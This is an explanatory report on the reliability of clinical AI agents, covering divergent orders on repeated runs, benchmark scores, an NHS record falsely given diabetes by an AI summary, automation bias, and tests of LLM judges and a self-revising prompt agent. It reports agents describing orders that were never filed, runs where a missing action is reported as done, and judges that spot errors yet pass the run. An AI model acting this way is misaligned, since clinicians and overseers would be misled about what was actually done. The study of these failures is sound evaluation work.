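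A hospital might therefore set the temperature to zero. When the researchers did this on their own computer and sent the same request 20 times, they got 20 identical replies in each of 12 test conditions. However, a shared server processes several users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which it adds and rounds numbers. With other traffic on the server, 4 of the 12 conditions produced more than one reply. This is evidence that temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical output. But the replies differed in wording and came from single questions, not full agent runs, so it isn't evidence that an agent's orders would change.

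The researchers also repeated the Qwen runs at 0.7 with eight-bit parameters instead of four-bit ones. The ten groups that had diverged before all diverged again, but in other ways:

| The ten divergent Qwen groups | Four-bit | Eight-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint divergence | 8 | 0 |
| Omission split | 4 | 10 |
| Clinical-content divergence | 0 | 3 |

An engineer who tested the four-bit version might have built a safeguard against misdirected orders, a failure the eight-bit version no longer had. The eight-bit version's main problem was that orders went missing on some runs. On these ten tasks, testing the four-bit version correctly predicted where the eight-bit version would be inconsistent, but poorly predicted what form the inconsistency would take.

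The rates probably don't apply to other agents, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't claim that they do. Their tasks fall into groups of similar tasks, and when they accounted for this, the plausible range for order-set divergence in two of the four columns was 0 to 100%. They also used MedAgentBench's original harness, in which the agent writes each web request itself. Chen and colleagues replaced this step with ready-made tools because it produced so many malformed requests.

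Results on MedAgentBench tasks vary widely with the model and the set-up. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 255 tasks derived from MedAgentBench, with tools working normally. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 13.3% of them and Qwen3-8B on 52.9%, or 87.8% when it reasoned at length before acting. The much larger Qwen3 32B passed only 45% of runs in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), which mainly studies whether automated judges detect wrong orders. The two studies used different tools and grading, so each score applies to a particular combination of model, tools and grader.

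### Success messages for orders that never arrived

Endpoint divergence, where the order is the same and only the address differs, can determine whether an order is stored. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one ServiceRequest (the FHIR resource for a test or referral) to two addresses on MedAgentBench's own record server. The server returned "201 Created" and stored the order at the address for service requests, but returned "400 Bad Request" and stored nothing at the general address one level up.

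During the benchmark, an agent that uses the wrong address never gets that error, because MedAgentBench does not pass write requests to the server. If it did, each run would alter the record, and someone would have to restore it before the next run; restarting the server takes around 90 seconds. The benchmark's program checks only that the order is readable as JSON, a common format for structured data, and replies that the order succeeded. The grading program later reads the order from the transcript. After the 1,000 runs, in which the agents filed 189 service requests, the server still held none.

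MedAgentBench discloses this design, but the agent receives only the success message, so it has no reason to try again. In a hospital, the same agent would get an error and might correct the address, so endpoint divergence may overstate how many orders would be lost in practice. None of the 251 runs that passed had used an address the server would refuse, so the grader did treat misdirected orders as failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest letting the server reject bad requests during the test, which would leave nothing to restore because a rejected request changes nothing.

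Even when a server stores an order, the agent can be left uncertain whether it did. Zhan and colleagues simulated a timeout in which the server stored the order but its confirmation never arrived. The agent gets the same error whether or not the order exists. When a program automatically repeated Qwen3-8B's request, the repeat created a duplicate order in 51 of 60 cases. Without automatic retries, the agent created five duplicates. Their own tool, MedGuard, checks the record for a matching new order before trying again, and it created no duplicates. But when the server was slow to display new entries, agents using MedGuard failed in all 60 cases with each of the four models tested.

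### How often an agent succeeds every time

Researchers often summarise consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, then

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

so an agent that is right 90% of the time would be right five times in a row only 59% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. If qᵢ is its probability of success on task i, then over N tasks

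pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢᵏ

An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has an average success rate of 90% and a pass^5 of 90%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the others has the same average, but its pass^5 is 66%. For a given average, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard. The 91% that Chen and colleagues obtained with one attempt per task could therefore mean a pass^5 anywhere from 62% to 91%.

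Repeated runs of the same task can also affect one another or share the same faults. An agent that keeps notes between runs may repeat an early mistake, and five runs on the same afternoon share a software version and any fault in the record server. Five successes from such runs are weaker evidence that the agent will succeed next month than five successes from independent runs.

Like an average score, pass^k doesn't show how the agent failed. An agent that omits a referral in one run and sends it to the wrong address in another gets the same zero as one that makes an identical mistake each time.

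### Frontier models

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) also tested models repeatedly, using stronger models and harder tasks than MedAgentBench's. It gave 12 models 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. In one, a patient whose adrenal glands make too little cortisol reports worsening fatigue. The agent has to compare the patient's hydrocortisone dose with recent test results, propose a new dose, order a cardiology referral and write a plan.

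The average task requires 27 tool calls. The record server carries out the agent's orders, and each task starts with a fresh copy of the record, which avoids MedAgentBench's problem with restoring it. The agent passes a task only if it meets every checkpoint.

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tested two models on 195 emergency-medicine tasks, also in a simulated record that the agent can change. Each task has more than 11 criteria on average, and the agent must meet all of them to pass.

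Both studies ran every task three times. Liu and colleagues define pass^3 on the PhysicianBench leaderboard as the share of tasks on which all three runs succeed. The table lists their four best models and both of Dent's. Its last column shows what pass^3 would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

| | pass@1 | Passed at least once in three runs | pass^3 | pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard |
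|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% | 9.9% |
| PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 3.2% |
| PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18.0% | 2.5% |
| PhysicianBench, GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| HealthCraft, Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.8% | 37.9% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| HealthCraft, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 24.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Every model passed all three runs far more often than the forecast in the last column, which multiplies the average pass rate by itself. The forecast is too low because each model's successes cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 28% of the PhysicianBench tasks on every run, about 43% on none, and about 29% on only some.

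Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 gives the chance that a model seen passing a task once would also pass the other two runs. For GPT-5.5, this was only about 60%. For GPT-5.4 on HealthCraft, it was about 25%.

HealthCraft's models ran at temperature zero, but the outcome still changed between runs on 24% of the tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 and on 21 to 22% for GPT-5.4. Dent attributes this to variation in the model providers' systems. Some of it may come from the grading, where one changed judgement is enough to turn a pass into a failure. A language model judged many of the criteria, and it gave the same judgement only 77% of the time when it graded the same criteria again.

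The harness also affected Dent's results. After he fixed six faults in it, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 4.6% to 12.6% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 26.8% to 24.8%. The faults had hurt GPT-5.4 more because it followed the faulty tool descriptions literally, whereas Claude adapted to the error messages. With the corrected harness, 27.5% of Claude's runs and 34.0% of GPT-5.4's still broke at least one safety-critical rule. On the longest workflows, where errors have more chances to accumulate, the two models passed 1% and 0% of runs.

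Liu and colleagues also found that 42.5% of GPT-5.5's missed checkpoints involved clinical reasoning and 19.4% involved carrying out actions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached the wrong overall conclusion, but more often left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described the correct order in their notes but never filed it. A doctor who read only the note could easily assume the order had been filed. The small models in the rerun study also finished without filing orders, so a better model and harness have not removed this failure.

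Fewer results exist for newer models. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PatientFlowSynth*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on searching synthetic patient charts, in tasks that involved no orders. They ran each task with and without an explanation that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished". The explanation raised the share of fully correct answers from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on cases where the chart held too little evidence to decide, it lowered the share of correct labels from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the explanation, some of those labels had been right by accident, because the agent also reports insufficient evidence when its search fails. Rerunning the agent on the same input can't reveal this sensitivity to wording, because the wording doesn't change.

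None of these studies shows how often a frontier model files different orders for the same patient. *FHIR-AgentEval* (Mokssit, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) came close. It set 43 appointment and genetic-testing tasks on a resettable record server and checked the server's state after each one. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, it ran each task three times but, like Liu and colleagues, compared only whether the runs succeeded. The orders themselves should be easy to compare. PhysicianBench logs every request its agents send, so anyone with the logs could count GPT-5.5's omission splits without running the model again.

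## Errors that reviewers miss: a false diagnosis in an NHS record and a test of automated judges

Hospitals commonly have a reviewer check an AI system's output before it affects a patient. The reviewer can prevent harm only by noticing an error and then stopping it. In London in 2025, a member of staff noticed that an AI-written summary was false, but the summary still entered the patient's record.

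### Tonsillitis recorded as diabetes

The patient was a healthy man in his mid-twenties. In the Fortune article *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reconstructed the events from the patient's account and medical records.

The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around the same time, an entry labelled "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his record at his general practice (GP), a family doctors' surgery in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Annie is a tool from the company Anima Health that summarises the letters and reports a practice receives.

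The entry described chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes late the previous year, and a list of drugs with doses. None of this was true, and the entry did not mention tonsillitis. The address on the source document was "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City", with an invented postcode.

These names look like placeholders from a sample letter. Perhaps the model received a blank or unreadable scan and wrote a typical hospital letter in its place. But nobody has published the input, and Anima did not answer Fortune's questions, so the cause is unknown.

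Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, explained how the entry got past review. A medical summariser, a worker who condenses incoming documents for the record, spotted the mistake and started correcting the draft. The summariser was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

The man later received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening. He worried briefly, then assumed it was an administrative error. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, he confirmed that he was not diabetic, and they found the AI-generated summary in his notes.

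Noble called the episode a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a person made the mistake but the tool made it more dangerous. Someone who gets distracted while writing a summary from scratch will probably leave the entry missing or half-finished. Here the result was a complete entry with plausible diagnoses and doses.

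Annie was a supervised drafting tool in this case, not an autonomous agent. Anima's launch announcement (2024) said the software reads a document, matches it to a patient, and suggests clinical codes and follow-up tasks "for your team to approve". The company estimated that staff needed at least 10 minutes to process a document by hand and promised to cut this by more than half. It also advertised that Annie "can't miss anything". That claim concerns missed diagnoses, but the London summary contained false ones.

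In the announcement, Anima also promised automated workflows. In its example, Annie would check blood results for abnormal fat levels and then text and email the patient to book an appointment. A tool that does this without asking anyone is much closer to an agent. For its current note-taking product, Anima still tells users to review notes, codes and actions before saving them.

### From a record entry to an invitation

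A GP practice records a diagnosis with a SNOMED code, an entry from a standard list of medical terms that other software can read. Under England's official guidance, *Diabetic eye screening*, a national system extracts every month the details of patients with diabetes codes and shares them with local services, which upload the data and invite the patients for screening.

Nolan presumed that the false summary led to the invitation but did not confirm this. The monthly extraction would not have picked up a prose summary alone, so someone probably saved a diabetes code with it. A manual referral is also possible.

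Screening services have to compare their own list with the extracted data every month. This helps them find people missing from one of the two, but a healthy person with a false code is on both. If a service is unsure whether to invite someone, the guidance is to send the invitation. This is sensible because an unnecessary eye photograph does little harm, while untreated disease can cause blindness. But it also makes it hard for the service to discover that a diagnosis is false.

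The case matters for agents because the later steps would have been the same if an agent had saved the entry. An agent could also read the record next, reason correctly from the angina, diabetes and drugs listed there, and still order the wrong treatment.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested how errors spread from one AI-written text to another. The researchers added synthetic AI notes to hospital records that predated language models, then had a language model summarise the records. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into the summaries, and standard quality metrics did not detect them. A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automated assessment on 22. Because the AI notes were synthetic, the study doesn't show how often such errors spread in real hospitals.

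False entries have appeared at more than one practice. AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, have put wrong drug names and diagnoses into NHS records, according to findings from the patient organisation Healthwatch England reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). The NHS was using 27 of these products, and none was regulated as a medical device.

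### How well people check AI drafts

In experiments with planted errors, reviewers often let mistakes through, though Noble may be right that the error at that practice was a one-off. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*), and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies.

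Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range applies to each error, 65 to 75% of the physicians missed each one, and the average physician sent about three of the four. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. This was a simulation, and doctors may read more carefully with real patients or less carefully when they have many messages to answer.

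Training does not seem to solve the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. According to NEJM Clinician, they could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with serious planted errors and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, calls this kind of over-reliance automation bias.

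An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

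The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and the figures may not apply to everyday practice. But the design resembles the early months of a successful pilot, in which reviewers see a long series of good outputs. Those outputs are evidence that the system works, but they may also make reviewers less likely to catch the next error.

This makes it hard to judge an AI tool by how much its users correct. At NYU Langone Health in New York, researchers tested AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI versions. A hospital that counted only the edits would have concluded that the AI summaries were better. The same caution applies to the physicians'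 approval rates in Utah's prescription pilot.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, meaning faults with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. Programming differs from medicine, but a false diagnosis in a well-written summary is also a silent defect.

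### Planting errors in correct runs

Because human reviewers miss so many errors, developers increasingly use an LLM judge alongside them or in their place. Ghafouri tested such judges by fault injection, which means deliberately putting a known error into a record to see whether a reviewer notices it. Unlike someone studying real failures, the tester knows exactly where the error is and has an otherwise identical run without it.

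Ghafouri started with MedAgentBench, the simulated health record in the rerun study, and added 15 medication tasks to its original 300. Two agents, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted every task twice. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. The checker is an ordinary program that verifies, for example, that the agent used the right patient's record and looked up the relevant blood test before ordering.

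The final set had 193 correct trajectories, of which 137 came from agents and 56 were scripts based on the benchmark's solutions. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error. Another 60 copies contained only harmless edits, such as an extra zero after a decimal, to test whether judges reacted to any change at all. Six judges assessed all 669 trajectories separately under eight combinations of instructions and available information, giving 32,112 verdicts.

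Ghafouri's main measure is paired discrimination. Each pair consists of a faulty trajectory and the correct one it came from. Let b₁₀ be the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty version, b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the correct version, and n the total number of pairs. Then

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

A judge's score is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of correct runs it flags. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags at random scores about 0.

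Suppose two judges each assess 100 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags both versions | 80 | 4 |
| Flags only the faulty version | 10 | 66 |
| Flags only the correct version | 5 | 1 |
| Flags neither | 5 | 29 |
| Faulty runs flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Correct runs flagged | 85% | 5% |
| Paired discrimination | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Judge A detects more errors than Judge B, but it is nearly useless because it flags almost everything. A warning from Judge B is better evidence of an error.

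In an even more extreme example, the real judges flagged 89% of the errors in the most dangerous category when they were given only the agent's final answer. None of those errors had changed the final answer, so the judges could not have detected them and must have flagged the correct versions of the same runs about as often.

### What the judges needed to see

The amount of information made more difference than anything else Ghafouri varied. The table shows averages for the six judges when they were told to examine each step.

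| What the judge sees | Δ when the error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ when the error changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests to the record | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

With a more general instruction, the judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of correct runs.

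Part of the first row is true by definition, because if the faulty and correct versions look identical to the judge, its expected discrimination is zero, however capable it is. But the 0.00 for changed answers is an empirical finding. A final answer that gives a potassium level of 4.1 looks fine unless the judge can compare it with the 3.1 in the record.

Showing the judges the record's responses raised their overall discrimination by 0.39, and by 0.64 for misreported values. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve overall discrimination, and lowered it by 0.18 for misreported values. Perhaps the judges accepted the agent's account and checked the data less closely, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

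When the judges saw the full trajectory, their overall discrimination was 0.75. The next table compares their results under that condition with those of the benchmark's grader and the rule-based checker. The last column counts an error as caught if most of the six judges flagged it.

| Planted error | Copies | Grader | Checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
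| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the test result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Required test never looked up | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Missing action reported as done | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
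| All errors | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a required laboratory check, because it compares orders with reference answers and the orders in these runs were correct. But an agent that orders potassium without looking at the blood test is correct only by luck, and the same behavior could kill a patient whose potassium is already high.

Agents also skip checks when no one has planted an error. The checker flagged nine (1.5%) of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader had passed. In all nine, the agent was right to order nothing but had never retrieved the result that would justify that decision.

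A grader with reference answers is useful for testing, but a hospital has no reference answers for a new patient. Ghafouri therefore combined the checker with the majority of judges, neither of which needs them, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. For each type except misreported values, either the checker or the majority caught every copy on its own. The 3% they missed, roughly 12 copies, must therefore all be misreported values, about a fifth of that type.

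The 97% figure also doesn't show how many false alarms the combination would raise in practice. The checker could not raise any on the correct trajectories, because Ghafouri had used it to select them.

False alarms matter because most real runs will not contain a serious error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty. The strongest judge would flag 85 of them, but it would also flag about 255 of the 9,900 correct runs, so only 25% of the flagged runs would be faulty. If 500 runs were faulty, that share would be 63%. Staff who repeatedly check warnings and find nothing wrong may start to dismiss them.

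MedGemma 27B, Google's medical adaptation of Gemma 3 27B, was no safer as a judge than the general model. Its discrimination was lower, at 0.73 against 0.81. When given the full trajectory and instructed to examine each step, it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

All six judges were open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, so the results may understate what frontier models can do. The medication results are also limited because 32 of the 34 correct medication orders were scripted rather than produced by an agent. Fixed rules determined how dangerous each error was, without review by clinicians, and only 12 errors fell into the most dangerous category. Each faulty run contained a single error in a short task. Real errors may be harder to catch, because an agent that has misunderstood a patient will often write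 reasoning that fits the mistake.

### Facts missing from a note

The judges in Ghafouri's study were given the task, which roughly specified what the agent was supposed to do. If the task was to order potassium when the level was low, a judge could look for the order. A reviewer of a clinical note usually has no comparable description of what the note should contain.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with consultation notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one flawed version. The flawed note lacked a fact from the conversation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. They then measured how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 on this scale, compared with 0 on Ghafouri's.

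Eight designs of automated judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. When the best design assessed one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Asking the judge to look for missing information did not help much, because it still had nothing specific to check.

Fox and colleagues caught more omissions when they had a model first list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. Both methods are large improvements, but they still miss most omissions. Fox works for Composo, which runs LLM judges commercially, though the results reflect poorly on the usual kind of judge.

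Given the real hospital letter, this kind of judge would have had a good chance of flagging Annie's summary, because the most obvious fault was invented content. It would have been much less likely to flag a summary that described the tonsillitis correctly but left out a penicillin allergy.

### What human and automated reviewers have in common

Human reviewers and LLM judges can catch only the errors they have the information to detect. The physicians in Utah worked from the facts the agent had gathered, much as the weakest judges worked from the agent's answer. The nurse in London had a better source than the record because the patient was in the room and could say that he did not have diabetes.

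Both also tend to miss particular kinds of error, which affects how much a second reviewer adds. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the point that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases. Let h be the probability that a person misses the error in a given case and j the probability that a judge misses it. If the two work separately, the share of errors that gets past both is

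average of (h × j) = (average h) × (average j) + covariance of h and j

The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for the person to catch are also hard for the judge. Suppose each misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second review catches nothing that the first missed.

Combining Ghafouri's six judges helped little, raising discrimination from 0.81 for the best judge to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. Adding the rule-based checker helped far more because it works differently. People and judges may also complement each other on omissions. Fox and colleagues note that physicians in the patient-message experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of either. No study here measured how often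 people and judges miss the same errors in an agent's orders.

Finally, a reviewer can notice an error without stopping it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had declared a run safe. In nine, the judge had identified that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run. The London summariser had also found the mistake before saving the wrong version. Software that discarded the AI's draft once someone began correcting it would probably have prevented that error, whereas a more observant reviewer would not have.

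## A clinical agent that got worse while improving itself

In the rerun study, the software stayed the same and only its orders varied, but some agents rewrite their own instructions to improve. In 2026, a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston showed that this can make them worse. Its agent twice reached a version that found no cases of one symptom, although it was still right about at least 95% of the notes it read.

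The group had built Pythia, a tool that writes and revises prompts, the instructions given to a language model. The group first used it to find signs of cognitive decline in doctors' notes. Mass General Brigham's *Autonomous AI agents detect early signs of cognitive decline* presented that system as needing no human intervention after deployment, but according to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor*, it was not yet in clinical use. The later failure also happened in research, so it affected no patients.

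### How the agent revises its instructions

Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, gave Pythia 400 notes, each from a different patient. Clinicians had marked whether each note showed shortness of breath (23% did), chest pain (12%) or brain fog (3%). Brain fog is a set of problems with memory, concentration and finding words that can follow COVID-19. Pythia revised its prompts using 200 development notes. The researchers kept the other 200 for validation, to test whether the prompts also worked on notes that Pythia hadn't used to revise them.

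Pythia consists of five agents, which in this experiment all ran on the model Llama 3.1 70B at temperature zero. The starting prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each round, one agent reads every development note and answers yes or no. The program then calculates two measures:

- Sensitivity is the share of notes with the symptom that the agent flags.
- Specificity is the share of notes without the symptom that it leaves unflagged.

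If both measures reach their targets, the process stops. Otherwise Pythia works on the one that falls short, starting with sensitivity if both fall short. To raise sensitivity, another agent explains which clues the classifier overlooked in each missed note, and a different agent uses these explanations to write a broader prompt. Two more agents analyze false alarms in the same way and add exclusions to the prompt. The experiment ran for seven rounds per symptom.

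Pythia also has a safeguard against getting worse. It compares each round with the previous one by F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of cases correctly flagged, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. F1 ranges from 0, when the classifier finds no cases, to 1, when it makes no errors. If F1 on the development notes falls, Pythia goes back to the previous prompt and keeps the failed one as an example of what to avoid.

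### Seven rounds of revision

Performance still got worse. The table gives F1 on the validation notes, and its last column comes from a separate attempt to fix the problem with a "guiding agent".

| Symptom | Share of notes | Round 1 | Round 7 | Best round | With guiding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) | 0.75 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) | 0.64 |
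| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) | 0.00 |

Sensitivity for brain fog swung between 100% and zero, falling to zero in rounds 3 and 6. Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle in which Pythia tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, missed real cases as a result, and then loosened it too far.

They also conclude that detection declined more for rarer symptoms, but the table only partly supports this. Brain fog was the only symptom for which detection collapsed completely, but F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and only 17% for chest pain, even though chest pain was about half as common.

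### How 97% accuracy can mean no cases found

Accuracy is the share of all notes that the agent classifies correctly. Six of 200 notes is 3%, so an agent that always answers "no" is right about the other 194 and has an accuracy of 97%. An agent that misses the same six notes and also raises four false alarms has an accuracy of 95%. These two examples match the range that Cagan and colleagues report for the rounds with zero sensitivity. The last row of the table is an invented example of a more useful agent.

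| Agent | Cases found, out of 6 | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Flags four wrong notes | 0 | 4 | 95% | 0 |
| Finds most cases | 5 | 12 | 93.5% | 0.43 |

The agent that finds most cases has the lowest accuracy. If p is the share of notes with the symptom, then

accuracy = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity

When p, the share of positive cases, is 3%, a fall in sensitivity from 100% to zero lowers accuracy by only three percentage points. A hospital that monitored only accuracy could easily miss the loss of sensitivity.

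Pythia aimed for sensitivity and specificity targets and compared rounds by F1, which is zero when the agent finds no cases. It didn't optimise accuracy, so accuracy explains how people could miss the failure but not why it happened. This counts against the further suggestion in the research group's own summary, CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), that chasing better scores taught the system to detect nothing.

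Cagan and colleagues' explanation is that when cases are rare, a small change to a prompt can greatly alter sensitivity. If the development notes also included about six with brain fog, each missed note lowered sensitivity by 17 percentage points, and Pythia might have rewritten the whole prompt because of one or two misses.

The small numbers also make some results uncertain. At 95% confidence, an agent that finds none of six cases could have a true sensitivity as high as 39%, and one that finds all six could have a true sensitivity as low as 61%. These ranges don't overlap, so the swings between zero and 100% were probably real. But the difference between 0.25 in round 1 and 0.44 in round 2 could come from a single note. An agent that flags two notes and is right about one scores 0.25, and correctly flagging one more raises its score to 0.44.

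### Two attempts to fix it

The researchers first added a guiding agent that checked the results after each round. When the results failed to improve, it paused the process and told Pythia to try a different approach.

For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes and zero on the validation notes. This is overfitting, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its examples instead of a pattern that holds elsewhere. For example, a prompt might list the exact phrases that six patients' doctors used and miss every patient whose doctor used different words. The guiding agent reduced the swings on the development notes, although CLAI's summary says they intensified. It did little harm for shortness of breath, where the validation score was the same as in round 1.

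The second remedy was a "selector agent", which ran after all seven rounds and chose the prompt with the highest F1 on the development notes. It prevented the collapse by choosing the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms, although the round 2 prompt was better for brain fog. Cagan and colleagues describe the same selection step as a standard part of Pythia, so the experiment mainly shows the harm in skipping that step and using the latest prompt.

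They argue that active guidance gives the system more ways to fit the development notes, while the selector only chooses among prompts written without knowledge of how it will choose. The first claim is convincing, but the second is less so because Pythia's own safeguard already compares prompts by F1 on the same notes.

The paper's headline result is that Pythia with the selector beat an expert word list by 331% on brain fog. This is also less impressive than it sounds, because the word list flagged every note and scored 0.058, which almost any sensible classifier would have beaten. Pythia was 7% better than the word list for chest pain and 5% worse for shortness of breath.

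### One model and three symptoms

The experiment used one language model, one tool and notes from one institution, and the paper reports one sequence of rounds for each symptom. Other models or tasks may behave differently. A stronger model might write better revisions, but it would still have only a handful of brain-fog notes to learn from.

Brain fog was both the rarest and the vaguest of the three symptoms. Doctors describe it inconsistently, so we can't tell from the experiment whether rarity or vagueness caused the collapse. Researchers could test this by removing notes that mention chest pain until only 3% of the remaining notes mention it, then running Pythia again.

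The group's earlier work on cognitive decline provides some evidence of overfitting in another task. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* reports that sensitivity fell from 0.91 on the notes used to refine the prompts to 0.62 on separate notes. The prompts had probably fitted the refinement notes too closely. The refinement notes contained equal numbers of patients with and without the condition, while the separate notes reflected its real frequency, but that difference alone should not lower sensitivity, which is measured only among patients who have the condition. The drop is not evidence of the same swings from round to round.

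### Test results for a version that no longer exists

If a hospital had tested the shortness-of-breath agent after round 6, when its F1 score was 0.76, and then let it keep revising itself, the score would have fallen to 0.41 one round later. The test result would have been accurate, but only for a version the hospital no longer used.

Testing every version before using it takes a lot of data when the condition is rare. To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is above 90%, an agent would have to find every case in a sample of at least 29, because an agent with 90% sensitivity would do that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If 3% of notes describe the condition, getting 29 cases means labelling about 970 notes. If the results influence the next revision, the agent can overfit to these notes as well, so the hospital will eventually need new ones.

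An agent that never revises itself can also change, because many products use a model that another company runs and can update. In Utah's prescription pilot, 1,250 reviews without a serious error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.24%. But if a supplier replaced the model after the first 1,000, only 250 reviews would describe the current version, and the upper limit for that version would be 1.2%. The earlier reviews would still be useful if the two models were similar, but the operator might have no way of knowing how similar they were.

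James Hennessy, a lawyer interviewed for Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), said an agent approved in January might operate substantially differently by July. Another interviewee noted that patients change too, and that emergency department patients after COVID-19 differed from those before it. When patients change, an old test can become misleading even if the software hasn't changed.

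### How US regulators treat planned changes

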